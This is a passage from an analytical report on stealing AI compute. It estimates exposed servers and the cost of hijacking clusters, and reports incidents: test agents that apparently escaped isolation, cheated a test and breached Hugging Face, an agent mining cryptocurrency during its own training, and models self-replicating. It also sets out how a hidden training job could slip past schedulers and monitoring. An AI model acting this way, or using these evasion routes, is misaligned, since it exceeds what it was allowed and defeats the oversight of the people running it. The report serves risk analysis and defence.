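| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 800 | 16 to 23 | 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 160 to 230 | 2030 |
| Grok 4 (outside estimate) | 40,000 | 800 to 1,100 | 2031 |

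These dates are early because they assume the thief keeps a cluster full of suitable chips for a whole year. By 2031, a frontier run would also be thousands of times larger than Grok 4's, if the present growth rate can last that long.

The gap between stealable compute and what frontier training needs may not keep widening. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million two years later, which is already more than a tenth of the world's stock. No developer can use more than the whole stock, so frontier runs will eventually have to grow no faster than the stock does. The gap would then stop widening, but it would close only if thieves got better at finding machines or keeping them.

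At current growth rates, stealable compute would catch up with the frontier within five years only if the other three factors combined rose about fivefold every year. Two of those factors are shares that can't exceed 100%.

### How many machines are exposed?

When Lumelsky and Elbaz described the first ShadowRay attacks in March 2024, thousands of Ray servers were open to the internet. By November 2025 they counted more than 200,000. The size of the increase is uncertain, because they call it tenfold in a caption, which implies a starting figure of about 20,000. At its usual growth rate, the world's stock of AI chips would have increased about sevenfold in those 20 months. The number of exposed servers therefore grew either slightly faster than installed compute or many times faster, depending on the starting figure.

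The count includes decoys, and it covers servers rather than GPUs. Suppose, however, that each exposed server had as much computing power as an average node in the ShadowRay cluster, on the generous estimate. All 200,000 would then equal 7,000 to 10,000 H100s, or roughly 0.05% of the world's stock. A thief who held every one of them for 30 days and used a quarter of each would get

10,000 × 0.25 × (30 ÷ 365) ≈ 205 H100-years

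This is about a quarter of the EU threshold. The estimate could be too high, because many exposed servers may have no GPU, or too low, because some may control whole clusters. It also doesn't include the extra compute that training on scattered machines requires.

Counts of exposed model servers have similar problems. SentinelLABS found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers but saw 36% of them only once, so a thief would find far fewer online on any given day.

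The security company Censys found 12,520 reachable services using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools and data, on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May (Callahan, 2026, *NadMesh Botnet Marks the Shift From AI Compute Theft to Credential Harvesting*). The rise is so large for eight days that part of it may reflect a change in how Censys counted. The count is also a poor measure of computing power, because many MCP servers only pass requests to a database or a website and need no GPU.

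Most of the world's AI chips belong to companies with large security teams. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the compute owned by everyone else still grew about sixfold in that time, if total compute followed its usual trend.

A customer who rents a well-protected machine can still leave the software on it open to anyone. SentinelLABS traced 32% of the exposed Ollama servers to the largest cloud companies, the same share it traced to home and telecom networks.

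### One very large victim

A thief could avoid the problems of scattered machines by breaking into a single huge cluster. The table shows how long a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take to reach two of the legal thresholds.

| Share of the cluster taken | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 days | 29 days |
| 5% | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 1% | 290 days | 8 years |

Nobody could plausibly hijack the whole cluster for 29 days without the owner noticing. If the cluster was busy, the owner's own jobs would stop, and hundreds of engineers would investigate. If it was idle, its power draw would jump by roughly 125 megawatts, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure for a smaller cluster. The owner would also get an enormous electricity bill for a month when nobody was supposed to be using the machines.

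Taking 5% is less obvious, but a job of that size would have to escape several kinds of monitoring for 1.6 years:

- The scheduling system assigns GPUs to jobs, so 5,000 of them would need an approved user or would have to be missing from the list of free machines.
- The stolen GPUs would draw about 6 megawatts and exchange large amounts of data with each other around the clock.
- Someone in the company would probably want the capacity. Renting 8,000 H100-years of compute costs between about $100 million and $490 million at the prices used earlier.
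- Hardware would keep failing. If failures were as common as in Meta's Llama 3 run, the thief would face more than two interruptions a day and about 1,400 in all, and the owner's technicians would repair many of the broken machines.

A thief who is senior at the company might be able to explain away some of this, for example by presenting the run as an authorised project. An outsider would find that much harder.

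The 58-day case is more worrying because some known intrusions have lasted at least that long, and a 5% difference between usage records and the job log might look like ordinary error. A thief who succeeded would have a model trained at the EU compute threshold.

As developers' fleets grow, a thief also needs to take a smaller share of them. Five thousand H100s were about 5% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2023 but 0.3% two years later. OpenAI rents most of its hardware from several providers, so one break-in wouldn't reach all of it. But Epoch AI believes most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and an unexplained job is probably harder to spot among thousands of short experiments than beside one large run.

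### Break-ins by AI

Until recently, the number of machines a group could hijack depended partly on how many skilled people it had. AI models can now do more of the work of hijacking them. Britain's AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that an attacker has to work through machine by machine. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI says real attacks of this kind take human experts many hours, days or weeks.

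AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. For shorter tasks, AISI had estimated in February that the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models then exceeded that trend.

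These results don't directly show how many chips a model could steal. The ranges are small, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI adds that the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. This matters a great deal for compute theft, because a long training run on stolen chips has to go unnoticed. The tests measure how well a model can get through a network, which helps in estimating the share of machines exposed, but they provide almost no evidence about how long the model could keep control of those machines.

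The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is better evidence, because the target was real. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. They found a way out and got into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models and datasets.

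OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from control of one small part of the company's system to administrator-level access on several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test and expected Hugging Face to hold the answers. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what had happened, and report on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

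The agents did take some compute. They ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, started new jobs on two of its clusters, and used an application hosted elsewhere as a relay. But they used this compute to reach data and passwords, and OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes no mining or model training. The servers were for processing datasets, so they may not have had GPUs worth stealing. With administrator access, though, the agents could probably have run other programs.

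OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signals. In May, one of its teams noticed agents using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the test. The company took an internal server offline only after the agents' activity had crashed it on 4 July. As with South Africa's Lengau supercomputer, the malfunction got more attention than the misuse.

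The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face break-in 12 days later, on 20 July. As an illustration, using 5,000 H100s for those 12 days would have given someone about 164 H100-years of compute, or a fifth of the EU threshold, though a job of that size might have set off other alarms.

### A botnet that looks for AI servers

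The NadMesh botnet is a recent example of criminals using automated break-ins to target AI services. QiAnXin XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, first observed it in early July 2026. The botnet finds servers, breaks into them and spreads with little human involvement. XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* says that it is built to search for AI services such as Ollama and put them near the front of its queue of targets.

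The botnet's operators seem more interested in what is stored on the machines than in the machines themselves. Their software collects cloud passwords, access to AI models and permissions to control other clusters. QiAnXin XLab doesn't report that the botnet uses captured GPUs for training or mining, and describes it as still at an early stage.

Callahan gives figures from the operators' own control panel, which lists 3,811 stolen AWS keys but only 12 or 16 active machines. The panel isn't very reliable, since it lists 17,700 deployments in total but 95,700 in the past day. Even so, stealing keys makes economic sense. If 1% of those keys each let a thief start one server with eight H100s, they would provide about 300 H100s, far more than a dozen or so hijacked servers are likely to contain. GPU quotas would then limit the theft, and the victims would see the charges on their bills.

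Most of the attacks QiAnXin XLab observed were also less specialised than the botnet's design suggests. According to Callahan, more than half targeted two common tools for running and building software that have little to do with AI. A botnet that infects any vulnerable machine it finds will mostly collect ordinary servers.

### Defenders can automate too

AISI says that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. Since the July incident, OpenAI has been using its own models to look for weaknesses in its most important systems. Owners have two advantages. They can examine their systems from the inside and fix the flaws they find, and they can stop a long training run once they notice it, even if they don't know how the intruder got in.

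The June alert at OpenAI shows the limit of monitoring. The tool worked, and staff correctly traced the activity to a test, but they let the test continue. More alerts wouldn't have helped unless someone had acted on them. Automatically stopping any suspicious job would be faster, but it would also interrupt legitimate work, and a company training a large model might lose a lot of money each time.

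Automation will probably widen the security gap between large clusters and neglected servers. The owners of the largest clusters can afford AI security tools and staff to act on what they find. A university department that has forgotten about a server won't scan it for flaws, however cheap scanning becomes. If the gap does widen, automated intrusion would give thieves more small machines but few of the large, well-connected clusters that training requires. The share of the world's servers exposed to theft could then rise quickly while the exposed share of its computing power hardly changed.

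This could be too optimistic. Attackers need only one way in, and a new flaw in widely used software could expose many large clusters before their owners could fix it. In the July incident, the agents found previously unknown flaws themselves. But a flaw that widespread would also lead owners everywhere to check their machines, which would shorten the time a thief could use them.

### When the AI itself takes the compute

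An AI agent can also use its owner's chips for tasks the owner never requested. The best-known example is ROME, an agent model from Alibaba that reportedly mined cryptocurrency during its own training. The story comes from a short passage in the developers' paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), which supports it but gives few details.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some like attempts to probe the internal network. The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. When the alerts kept coming, they compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They saw in the logs that the agent had started the relevant actions itself.

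The developers report that the agent, which they were training with reinforcement learning, diverted GPU capacity from training to cryptocurrency mining and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. None of the training tasks called for mining. The developers describe both behaviors as "instrumental side effects" of training.

The matching times and logs are reasonably good evidence that the agent did this. But the developers don't say how many GPUs it used, how long it used them or how much it earned. They also don't explain who would have received the money or how mining could have helped with any task. The agent may have been repeating something from its training data, which included a lot of public code and records of people working at a command line. Calling the behaviour "instrumental" suggests a purpose that the published evidence doesn't establish.

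The ROME case would have looked normal in chip-governance terms, because the chips were in the right place and the people running the training were entitled to use them. The firewall caught the mining by its outside traffic, and might have missed an agent that used the same GPUs for a job that stayed inside the cluster.

An AI agent might also spread to other people's machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could break into a vulnerable machine and set up a working AI agent on it that could then attack another machine. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Among slightly older models, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% and GPT-5 in none.

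The 81% is a success rate for installing a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model, because Claude and GPT models can't access their own parameters, as The Decoder explains. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and the best of them, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of attempts. A chain that Opus 4.6 started would therefore presumably continue at Qwen's success rate.

At a 33% success rate, a copy that attacks only one machine produces an average of 0.33 new copies, so replication soon stops. A copy that attacks four produces an average of 1.3, so the number of copies grows until suitable targets run out. This assumes targets as weak as those in the experiment, which the researchers deliberately made vulnerable. They also told the agents to replicate, so they measured ability rather than inclination. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely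 theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using such agents than about models spreading on their own.

Hardware would also limit the spread. In a 16-bit format, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 gigabytes, and in the experiment it ran on one A100. Few exposed servers are likely to have that much graphics memory, though a compressed copy would fit on a good gaming card. If 1,000 copies each occupied an A100 for a month, they would use about 26 H100-years of compute, or 3% of the EU threshold, mostly to run themselves.

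An agent might not need to leave its developer's network to steal compute. In the July tests, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator control of a cluster in the company's own research environment. OpenAI describes that environment as a supply of isolated workspaces for training and testing agents, so controlling the cluster isn't the same as controlling the GPUs that train its models. In September, AISI found that in simulations a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models did.

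Developers increasingly let agents run experiments, and an agent with that permission could start an extra job without breaking into anything. The scheduling system would list the job under an authorised user, so someone would have to check what the job was for to catch it.
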